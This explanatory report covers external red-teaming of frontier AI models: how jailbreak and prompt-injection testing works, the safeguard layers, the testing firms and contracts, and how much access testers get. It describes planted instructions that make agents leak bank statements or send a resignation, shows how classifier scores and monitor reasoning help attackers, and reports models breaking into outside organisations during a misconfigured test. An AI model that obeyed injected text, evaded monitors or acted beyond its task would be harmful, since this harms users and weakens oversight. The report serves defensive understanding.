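# External red-teaming of frontier AI models: how jailbreak and prompt-injection testing partnerships work and what they publish

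## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the reasons for outside testing

In external red teaming, outsiders look for an AI system's weaknesses by attacking it with the developer's permission. Developers are the companies that train and release the most capable ("frontier") models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An outside tester can be any firm, non-profit, government institute or individual not employed by the developer. Gray Swan, for instance, builds automated tools for attacking AI systems. Other testers are specialists in a field such as biology, or public bodies that work under agreements with developers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing takes place both before and after a model's release. Some findings appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes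 with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two attacks that come up repeatedly in external red-teaming. People often confuse them because both work through text that a model reads, but they differ in who writes the text and who is harmed.

### Two attacks and their victims

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they should block. For example, a school's tutoring chatbot might be set up to explain a novel but not to write a pupil's essay about it. If a pupil keeps rewording the request until the chatbot writes the essay, the teacher who marks it in good faith is deceived. In more serious jailbreaks, too, the person typing wants the output and the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as a hospital whose files are locked by the resulting ransomware.

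*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about one of its most capable models, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately blocks as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests, so someone who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each task.

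How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on both its reach and its uplift, which is the ability an attacker gains beyond what existing tools and information already give. In a follow-up on the same model, Anthropic measures uplift against the scanners, public attack tools and other resources that an attacker could use anyway. A real jailbreak can embarrass the developer without giving an attacker any new ability.

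A prompt injection consists of instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the interests of its user or operator (the business that runs a product on top of the model). OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a mild case in which a user asks an AI to look for apartments that meet certain criteria, and one listing contains hidden instructions to recommend it regardless of what the user wants. The user ends up with a worse apartment and may never notice the manipulation. In a more serious case from the same post, a user asks an AI to deal with the night's email, and a planted message leads it to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

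That second case needs an agent, a model that takes actions such as browsing, sending mail or buying things on somebody's behalf. A model that only chats with one person has few places where a stranger could plant instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls the attack "agent hijacking" or "indirect prompt injection". The word "indirect" matters because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's current flagship model, also uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the developer or operator. There the user is the attacker, which makes the attack much closer to a jailbreak.

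A tester looking for jailbreaks acts as a dishonest user, while one testing for prompt injection acts as a third party who never communicates directly with the model and whose planted instructions reach it while it works for an honest user. Prompt-injection testers also have to check that the agent still completes the user's legitimate task, because an agent that ignored every document it opened would be safe from planted instructions but useless to that user.

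Developers do not claim they can fully prevent either attack. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post on its browser agent, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Developers therefore rely on several defences at once.

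### One request, several layers

Safeguards are the layers of protection against misuse: the model's refusal training, classifiers, usage monitoring, and account bans. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's published descriptions let readers follow a request, such as one asking its model Claude for working ransomware, through these layers.

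The person first needs an account, and Anthropic has defences against fraudulent ones. An input classifier then checks the request. If the classifier doesn't flag it, the request goes to the model, which is trained to decline such work. If the model starts to comply, an output classifier checks the answer as it streams out. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper, relies mainly on the output classifier to filter what the model produces, and pairs it with the input classifier to catch attempts to get round it.

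According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier fires, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model, and the user gets a notice.

Other safeguards work after the conversation has ended. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. This analysis might catch an attacker who passes every earlier check by splitting the ransomware into a dozen innocent-looking requests. The company then issues a warning or, in severe cases, closes the account. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats, as well as a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

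An attacker who talks the model out of its refusal has therefore broken one layer, but still has to get past the output classifier and the monitoring. Developers often test the layers separately for this reason. The jailbreak results in the Astra system card come from the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About two in five of these adversarial requests got past the older model's refusals, but the tests did not measure how many would have got past the classifiers as well.

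Serious misuse also tends to require more than one answer from a model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) makes this point about biology, where causing harm often means combining many accurate pieces of information. Each further question gives the safeguards another chance to work.

If each of three layers missed, for illustration, one attack in ten, one in a thousand would get through all three, provided the misses were independent. That is a best case, because the independence is doubtful. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from a classifier, and an output can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't see the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, addresses this with classifiers that evaluate an output in the context of the conversation, and it reserves the more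 compute-intensive checks for content that a lighter one has already flagged. Banning an attacker's account also cannot take back an answer the attacker has already copied.

The layers also inconvenience everyone else. When Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5, it accepted that the classifiers would block more harmless requests and expected users to find this frustrating.

### What red teaming measures, and what other assessments measure

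Attacking safeguards is only part of the work that outsiders do for developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) distinguishes the kinds of work more carefully than most documents do. OpenAI uses "red teaming" to mean stress-testing particular safeguards and supplying data for building new tests, and it treats this as separate from the three forms of assessment that the post describes.

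In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to judge a capability. For GPT-5, these evaluations included offensive cybersecurity, planning laboratory work, and acting autonomously over long tasks. The aim is to find out what the model can do, so some testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions both with and without the safeguards.

Methodology review is used when outsiders cannot easily run the experiment. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained them adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of them. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for this, so external assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results, and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected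 the others.

Expert probing relies on the judgement of people with practical experience in a field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, which developers use in testing and do not release. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Such an exercise shows how much help the model could give if its refusals failed, but not whether the refusals hold, because a helpful-only model refuses nothing.

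A favourable result therefore means different things in a capability evaluation and a red-teaming exercise. If a capability evaluation finds little dangerous ability, a jailbreak has little to release. But when a red team fails to break the safeguards, the model may still have the full dangerous ability, and we learn only that these testers did not reach it in the time and with the access they had. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also treats capabilities and safeguards as separate questions. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, it describes evaluating misuse safeguards alongside its work on capabilities, and asks developers to state what a safeguard must prevent, and against whom, before they collect evidence that it works.

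### The early history, 2022 to 2024

This narrow sense of "red teaming" is fairly recent, and older documents use the term for almost any probing by experts. In a July 2023 post, for example, Anthropic described a project in which it spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who used a secure interface to a model without the public product's monitoring and enforcement. The experts learned to jailbreak the model, but Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether it could supply dangerous biological knowledge, a question that would fall under capability evaluation or expert probing in OpenAI's later scheme. Five days before the post appeared, Anthropic had joined commitments announced at the White House on July 21, which included "internal and external security testing" of AI systems against risks such as those from biology and cyberattacks.

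OpenAI had started earlier, with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and later used outside red teamers for GPT-4 and subsequent releases. It also recruited individual testers into a Red Teaming Network. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what the company had learned. It presents a campaign as a series of choices about whom to recruit, which version of the model to give them, what instructions and interface to provide, and how to turn the findings into tests. It still uses "red teaming" to include scientists' assessments of how well the o1 models could develop experimental protocols. The paper covers practice up to November 2024, when the models were much weaker and automated attackers played a smaller part.

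### Why outsiders, and why machines

The reasons Ahmad and colleagues gave for outside testing remain more relevant than their examples. Outsiders have expertise that developers lack, such as in medicine, law or regional politics. They also find problems that nobody thought to look for. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In tests of the DALL-E systems, they found that visual stand-ins for sexual content got past the existing filters, which OpenAI strengthened before release.

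OpenAI later made the same point using the terms "blind spots" and "self-confirmation". A company that designs a safeguard and its test, then grades the result, may repeat the same mistake at all three stages.

The last reason for outside testing is credibility, which is currently the weakest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the developer commonly chooses the testers, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its third-party assessors publish. An outsider's finding can improve a safeguard even if it is never published, but it makes the safeguard more credible only if it is published in a form the developer did not shape.

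Human testers are slow and expensive, and they can try only a limited number of attacks. The first benefit of automation is that tests are easier to repeat. After people found gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 generate many variations, and turned the collection into a test it could rerun cheaply. For Astra, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the fixes still worked.

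Scale is the other argument. OpenAI reports that an automated attacker aimed at its browser agent found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. An automated attacker also improves as its underlying models improve. It can make enough attempts to measure attack success rate on a large scale. This is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal, and it means little without the number of attempts. But CAISI warns that real adversaries keep adapting to defences, so a fixed set of old attacks gradually becomes a test of whether the developer has fixed its past mistakes.

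Every successful test, manual or automated, produces a working attack. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard, since exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. The field usually handles this through coordinated disclosure, a practice taken from computer security in which the finder tells the affected developer first and publishes only after an agreed time or a fix. A patch often resolves an ordinary software flaw, but Anthropic concedes that jailbreaks are harder to find and patch, so a finder is less sure when it is safe to publish.

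## Who does the testing, who pays, and what the contracts say

A contract signed before testing often determines whether a tester may publish a jailbreak. The terms vary with the kind of tester. A start-up that sells attacks as a service relies on repeat customers, while a government institute has its own budget and its own reasons for secrecy.

### Four kinds of tester

Developers hire firms such as Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as customers that wanted to know how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. A test takes days or weeks, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (New York Times, August 2026). Irregular typically places a model in a closed environment, tells it to break into a target by whatever means it needs, and scores its performance. Sometimes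 the task is impossible, and Irregular scores the model on the techniques it tries. The firm then recommends safeguards. Most of this work measures what a model can do, so it is closer to capability evaluation than to red teaming in the narrow sense.

Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shared a contractor, Irregular, one error affected all three in the summer of 2026. According to Frenkel, Irregular made a configuration error that gave the companies' models access to the internet during tests, and the models then broke into outside organisations. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said the firm had fixed the error. Developers share testers partly because few organisations can do the work, and OpenAI wants more organisations that can.

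According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI enlisted two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine one part of the attack, and they wrote a joint assessment. Non-profits often bring their own research questions. METR studies how long a task a model can complete unaided, and FAR.AI, another non-profit, looks for ways to get past developers' safeguards.

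Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees. Anthropic lists UK AISI and CAISI, along with METR, among the organisations that have tested its models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers as voluntary. The centre uses these agreements to evaluate models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name appears in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

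Individual experts usually test as members of a large group. More than 100 people from 29 countries tested GPT-4o for OpenAI. One of them was Torin van den Bulk of ControlPlane, a security consultancy that describes his work in a case study titled *OpenAI*. He also tested Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. He started with live access to unfinished versions, and OpenAI changed the safeguards as the testers reported problems. OpenAI credits such testers in its system cards, and ControlPlane uses the credit to advertise its services.

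| Tester | Who sets the scope | Who pays | How long it lasts | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted firm (Gray Swan, Irregular) | The developer and the firm, by contract | The developer | Days or weeks for an Irregular test; some firms sell continuous testing | Scores, transcripts, recommended safeguards, a mention in the system card |
| Non-profit (METR, FAR.AI) | The non-profit chooses its methods; the developer decides on access | The developer offers money or credits; some testers decline and rely on other funders | Varies by project | Advice to the developer and sometimes a separate public report |
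| Government institute (UK AISI, CAISI) | The institute's public remit, within a voluntary agreement | The taxpayer | Usually some period before release | Findings for the developer and the government, some of them public |
| Individual expert | The developer, through its instructions to testers | The developer, where the expert takes payment | From a few sessions to months; Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity project ran for six | Examples of failures, expert judgements, prompts that the developer can reuse as tests |

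### Gray Swan, from university laboratory to supplier

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. That year they found a type of jailbreak that worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated Forbes profile published in Forbes BiH, says the idea for the company came from that discovery and that the original weakness no longer exists.

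OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer less than a month after the launch. It used Gray Swan's technology to test whether jailbreaks could make its o1 models produce violent content or malicious code. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company ByteDance have since become customers.

Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers attacks by an automated system, a crowd or a small private team. Gray Swan adapts the automated system to the developer's own policies and uses it to measure how much effort it takes to make a model break them. The company can then compare versions of the model, different safeguard settings and rival developers' models. The crowd comes from Gray Swan's public contests. The private team consists of the best contestants, and the developer receives reproducible transcripts, severity judgements and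 the raw record of attempts.

Besides testing models, Gray Swan sells companies that release open-weight models a form of safety training meant to be harder to remove afterwards. A developer could therefore buy both the safety training and the test of it from the same supplier.

The second market is companies that deploy AI rather than build it. Gray Swan sells them Shade, which attacks a customer's agents in the setting where they work, and Cygnal, which blocks hostile inputs and unsafe outputs while the agents are running. Snowflake, a data company, uses Gray Swan's software to test a coding agent and a general-purpose agent that it sells to customers. In one scenario Forbes BiH describes, the software looks for prompt injections, on outside websites or in tools, that might make a Snowflake agent email unpublished earnings to an attacker.

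Gray Swan trains Shade and Cygnal on attacks that people discover in its contests, so an attack on a frontier model can improve a filter that protects a bank. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, a company page, gives the number of contest participants as more than 23,000, up from the 15,000 in the Forbes profile. Few other firms could assemble such a collection of new attacks, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

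In May 2026 Gray Swan announced a $40 million funding round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Forbes BiH reported a valuation of $200 million. Gray Swan (2026) claims to have more than 20 customers and to be cited in 11 recent system cards. Snowflake, a customer and partner, also invested through its venture arm. Frontier developers still supply most of Gray Swan's revenue.

Gray Swan once tried to keep some distance from regulation. In July 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required independent audits of the largest models, and Gray Swan adviser Dan Hendrycks had links to the bill. Gray Swan (2024) responded that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company". Hendrycks gave up his whole stake to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.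 Gray Swan's current sales page offers documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors". Providing this documentation is not auditing, but the company now profits when its customers have auditors to satisfy.

### The terms OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. They appear to come from more than one agreement, because two call the tester a "Supplier" and the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". The agreements cover assessments before release, which OpenAI treats as separate from red teaming. Red teamers may sign different agreements, though the same problems would come up.

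The first obligation is non-disclosure, which OpenAI says allows it to share confidential material with testers. Confidential information covers whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products, programming techniques, customers, suppliers and research, unless it is already public, the tester already had it, or the tester got it legitimately from somebody else. The tester must keep this information secret and may use it only for the job. In the third excerpt, a tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

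None of the excerpts contains an exception for a tester who voluntarily warns a regulator or another developer. This matters because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. One that Fredrikson and Kolter found in 2023 worked on models from four companies. At least under these excerpts, a tester who found a similar jailbreak on an unreleased OpenAI model would need OpenAI's written permission before telling the other three.

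Either the tester keeps the right to use its work for research, academic publication and education, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. The second wording implies that in some agreements OpenAI owns the work. In both cases the use must be non-commercial, which is easy for a university to satisfy but harder for a testing firm, whose technical report may also advertise its services. The excerpts do not define "commercial".

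The tester must also get OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that passed it: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. But the clause as published does not restrict OpenAI to those two grounds, and it sets no deadline, so the tester could not publish if OpenAI did not answer.

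Under a separate rule for unreleased models, OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models", everything they produce, and any work that the tester "created or discovered" by using them. An attack that a tester discovers by using one of these models therefore becomes OpenAI's confidential information, even if the tester invented every part of it.

The contract is also confidential. Without OpenAI's consent, a tester cannot disclose its terms, so it cannot tell readers of a favourable report whether the company had the power to block it. OpenAI partly solved this by publishing the excerpts, since public information no longer counts as confidential. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, and a tester who thought them unrepresentative would be barred from explaining why.

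In the third excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after a piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt doesn't specify whether a working attack on a model could count as the developer's trade secret. A developer could argue that it does, because the attack reveals how the safeguards work.

### One attack, before and after release

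Suppose that a university team tests an unreleased OpenAI model in March and finds a universal jailbreak. The company releases the model in June.

In March, the jailbreak and the outputs it produced are both confidential, and under all three excerpts the team may publish nothing without written approval. Even saying that it had found a universal jailbreak would disclose a result of its work. This restriction is reasonable because the developer has had no chance to fix the weakness, and a description could help attackers on the day of release.

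The release may not lift confidentiality from everything the team tested. The first excerpt defines a non-public model by its status on the date when the tester proposes to publish, so a model that was secret in March may no longer be secret in June. However, the definition also covers "versions and snapshots". If OpenAI retrained the model in April because of the team's report, the version the team attacked was never released, so its outputs would stay confidential and OpenAI would control the evidence of the flaw it had fixed.

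If OpenAI released exactly the version that the team tested, the team's freedom to publish depends on which excerpt is in its contract. Under the first, the team still needs approval for any publication. Under the second, its work is confidential whatever the status of the model. Under the third, it may publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from the generally available version.

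A team with the third set of terms can therefore repeat the attack on the public model and publish those results. It would have to leave out what happened in March, including how the safeguards changed between the two dates. That comparison may be the most useful part for anyone who wants to know whether outside testing improves models.

A hobbyist who finds the same jailbreak on the public model in July has no agreement with OpenAI beyond the ordinary terms of use and could post it the same afternoon. So the contract restrains the people who found the weakness first and reported it responsibly, but does little to stop the attack from becoming public. Unlike coordinated disclosure, the approval clause has no end point. The nearest equivalent is the two-year limit in the third excerpt, and by then the result would be mostly of historical interest.

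The non-commercial condition creates a further problem for testing firms. Gray Swan advertises Cygnal as software trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest frontier models. If it had signed the terms in OpenAI's second excerpt, it could not use attacks from that engagement in a product for other customers, because those terms let the tester use its own work only to perform the service. Gray Swan's actual contract may well differ, and attacks from its public contests come under other terms. Still, a firm that sells such a product may value the right to reuse attacks more than the right to publish them.

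### Paid by the company under test

A developer that hires an outside tester chooses the tester, agrees on the scope with them and usually pays for the work. OpenAI's terms also require its approval for publication. These powers have ordinary justifications, since someone has to pay and a company cannot give unreleased models to everyone who asks. But together they give the developer several ways to discourage unwelcome results without asking the tester to change them.

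Gray Swan is an example of the commercial pressure on testing firms. Most of its revenue depends on a handful of developers. It also advertises that developers cite it more than any other red-teaming partner, and developers decide whom to cite. If it embarrassed a customer, it could lose both the contract and the citation.

Other incentives discourage leniency. Gray Swan's reputation depends on breaking models that others cannot, and a report with no findings would be poor publicity. It can also sell Cygnal more easily if customers believe the underlying models are vulnerable. A commercial tester may therefore have reason to exaggerate weaknesses in general while going easy on a particular customer.

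OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in 2024, and he chairs the safety and security committee, which oversees major model launches. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, which OpenAI pays to test its models. His expertise is a good reason to want him on the committee, but when it considers launching a model that Gray Swan helped test, he has a financial interest in Gray Swan's good relations with OpenAI. Hendrycks divested over a less direct conflict, which concerned a bill that might have created demand for audits.

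OpenAI's first response to such worries is that payment never depends on an assessment's result. This rule removes the crudest incentive, a bonus for a clean report, but it does not cover future contracts. A tester that wants to work on the next model can guess which results would make an invitation more likely, even if no agreement mentions them. This is not evidence that any tester has softened a finding, but it makes the possibility hard for outsiders to rule out.

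OpenAI offers compensation to all of its third-party assessors and says that some refuse it on principle. Refusing does most for a tester's independence when the tester has a secure income from elsewhere. But OpenAI also counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, and a tester who turns down a fee may still need those credits to run thousands of attempts. Unpaid testers also need access to the next unreleased model, which only the developer can give. Like paid testers, they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from unreleased models.

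Having several funders also helps protect a testing firm's independence. Gray Swan has investors and more than 20 customers, so losing one developer's business could hurt it without closing it. Its developer customers are also rivals, so favouring one in a side-by-side comparison would damage its standing with the others. This protection is weaker where customers share an interest, and all of them benefit if the usual tests are ones that a well-run company can pass. Government institutes don't rely on developers' fees, but under a voluntary agreement they still depend on the developer's willingness to provide its next model.

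One way to measure how commercial ties affect testers' reports would be to give the same model to several testers, some with ties to the developer and some without, and compare what they report. It would also help to agree on publication terms before testing begins, so that the developer could not set them after seeing the results.

A few developers and customers have bought testing companies rather than just hiring testers. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company of a little over 20 employees that makes tools for testing models and agents for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use these tools. OpenAI promised to keep the existing tools open source, so anyone can inspect how they score a model.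 Still, companies that use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. Security vendors have made similar purchases. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Although such vendors do not train frontier models, they sell the defences that a worrying test result would lead a customer to buy.

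Somebody must also have the authority to act on an independent finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Google DeepMind pair an independent audit with a clear line of decision-making, because the institute could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. People who want to launch a model can privately overrule an auditor who reports only to them. Anthropic states that independent outside parties review its periodic risk reports, and that the reports go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect board members.

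### What is voluntary and what the law requires

In the United States, outside testing is voluntary under federal policy, and so are CAISI's agreements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could offer the government access to certain models before release.

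Under the order, agencies first develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. A developer could offer only three days and still be within the framework. Under the order's terms, none of this can be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order addresses models' cyber capabilities and does not require developers to let anyone attack their safeguards.

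The administration finished the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare. The text of the order does not require a license, although a developer might find it awkward to decline an offer from agencies that also buy its products. Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, which would then lose one of the few testers independent of both developers' money and the US government.

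Guidance issued later, on October 16, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is also voluntary. It lists ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the recommended preparations include independent external auditors. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for agents that depart from their instructions on their own, as in the accidents during Irregular's tests. They do not treat actions resulting from prompt injection as a primary cause of such incidents.

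Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, though their own staff may do it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, commit to independent external evaluation as well as their own. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can propose another way of doing so.

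California's SB 53, the law for which Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, requires large developers to publish how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer can report that none were and still comply. The earlier SB 1047 went much further and would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

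Large American developers have since promised more than these laws require. On December 3, 2026, administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss a voluntary accord that the companies had signed with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Each company would also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

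## What access outside testers receive

Outside testers can judge only what the developer lets them see. Someone who attacks the public product can tell that an attack failed, but usually has to guess whether a classifier blocked the request, the model refused, or the model didn't know the answer. Developers can remove much of this guesswork by giving testers more access to the system, but almost any such access would also help a real attacker who obtained it.

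The kinds of access can be roughly ranked from least to most extensive, starting with use of the public product and ending with work inside the developer's office. Testers do not always move through them in that order.

### The public product and early versions

Testers who use the public product face roughly what an attacker would, because every safeguard is switched on, including account bans. The developer shares no confidential information, but anyone else can already exploit any weakness the testers find.

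Giving testers early versions of a model leaves the developer time to fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved during training, as well as the final launch candidates. A tester who sees several versions can check whether a weakness disappears as training continues. But the developer has to trust the tester with knowledge of an unreleased product, and results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

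Some testers get access both before and after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team used it to learn how the system's parts worked together, then attacked the released version.

### The two lists of September 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they had given government testers. OpenAI's account covers UK AISI's work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, which began that May. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both US CAISI and UK AISI, which mainly tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4.

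| Kind of access | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models with fewer protections | Helpful-only variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, including helpful-only variants |
| Unfinished safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Prototypes, including several early versions of the classifiers |
| Feedback from the safeguards | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores in real time |
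| Documents | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | Safeguard architecture, documented vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
| Enforcement | Account bans and some other mitigations switched off | Not listed |
| Contact with staff | Meetings about once a week | Daily channels in critical phases and frequent technical sessions |

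A jailbroken answer can look alarming and still be wrong. To judge what a jailbreak obtained, testers can put the same question to a helpful-only model, which does not refuse, and compare the two answers. Anthropic says these models made the scoring of harmful outputs more precise. Its range of configurations also let testers develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. A helpful-only model is probably the worst item on either list to have stolen, because the thief would not need a jailbreak.

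Access to safeguard prototypes lets testers find flaws while the design is still easy to change. After launch, a developer has to keep the old safeguard running while it builds a new one. But a prototype's weaknesses may survive into the finished version, and one set of safeguards may protect several models. A tester who leaked what they learned about a prototype could therefore expose products that were never part of the test.

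Testers who can see classifier scores learn more from failed attempts than ordinary users, who learn only whether the system blocked a request. If a classifier blocks everything it scores above 0.5, the public product would block two attempts that score 0.98 and 0.55, but a tester with the scores would know that the second nearly got through. An attacker with the same scores would need fewer attempts and would attract less attention.

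OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before reaching a verdict, so that testers could find vulnerabilities more efficiently. A score shows how suspicious a message looked, but the reasoning can show what the monitor misunderstood, for instance if it mistook a dangerous question for school chemistry. The written reasoning may leave out part of what drove the verdict, so testers still have to confirm each explanation by experiment. A leak of the reasoning would also be worse for the developer than a leak of scores, because it would explain the monitor's mistakes in plain English.

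Design documents and lists of known weaknesses save even more time. Anthropic says they helped testers concentrate on high-value areas instead of "searching blindly". But if a list of unrepaired weaknesses leaked, it would save an attacker much of the work of finding them. Testers who start from the developer's list may also look where the developer has already looked. It might be better to let a team work without the documents for a week or two before handing them over.

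Neither company listed what it withheld, but their lists of what testers received don't include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a private copy.

### Reading a result in the light of the access

Suppose two teams spend a month testing the same biological safeguards. A university team uses ordinary accounts, several of which are banned, and finds no universal jailbreak. A government team can see classifier scores and cannot be banned, and it finds a universal jailbreak in the third week. Both teams report their results truthfully, but their reports give readers opposite impressions of how strong the safeguards are.

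UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards with access that real attackers would not have. It could see the monitors' reasoning and details of the safeguards' design, and it was exempt from bans. OpenAI concludes that malicious users would have much more trouble reaching some of the failures the institute found.

Even with bans switched off, testers could learn how bans would affect an attacker by counting the moderation flags they set off. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's judgment, developing a universal attack towards the end of the intensive testing took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of flags. An attacker with an ordinary account would probably have been banned before finishing.

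Findings that relied on privileged access should still not be discounted much. Bans slow an attacker only if the developer recognises him when he opens a new account. Privileged access also partly substitutes for time, so a large, patient group might find the same attack without it. Once found, the attack may work for people who have no special access. Cryptographers have long designed systems to withstand an opponent who knows everything except the key, because designs tend to leak.

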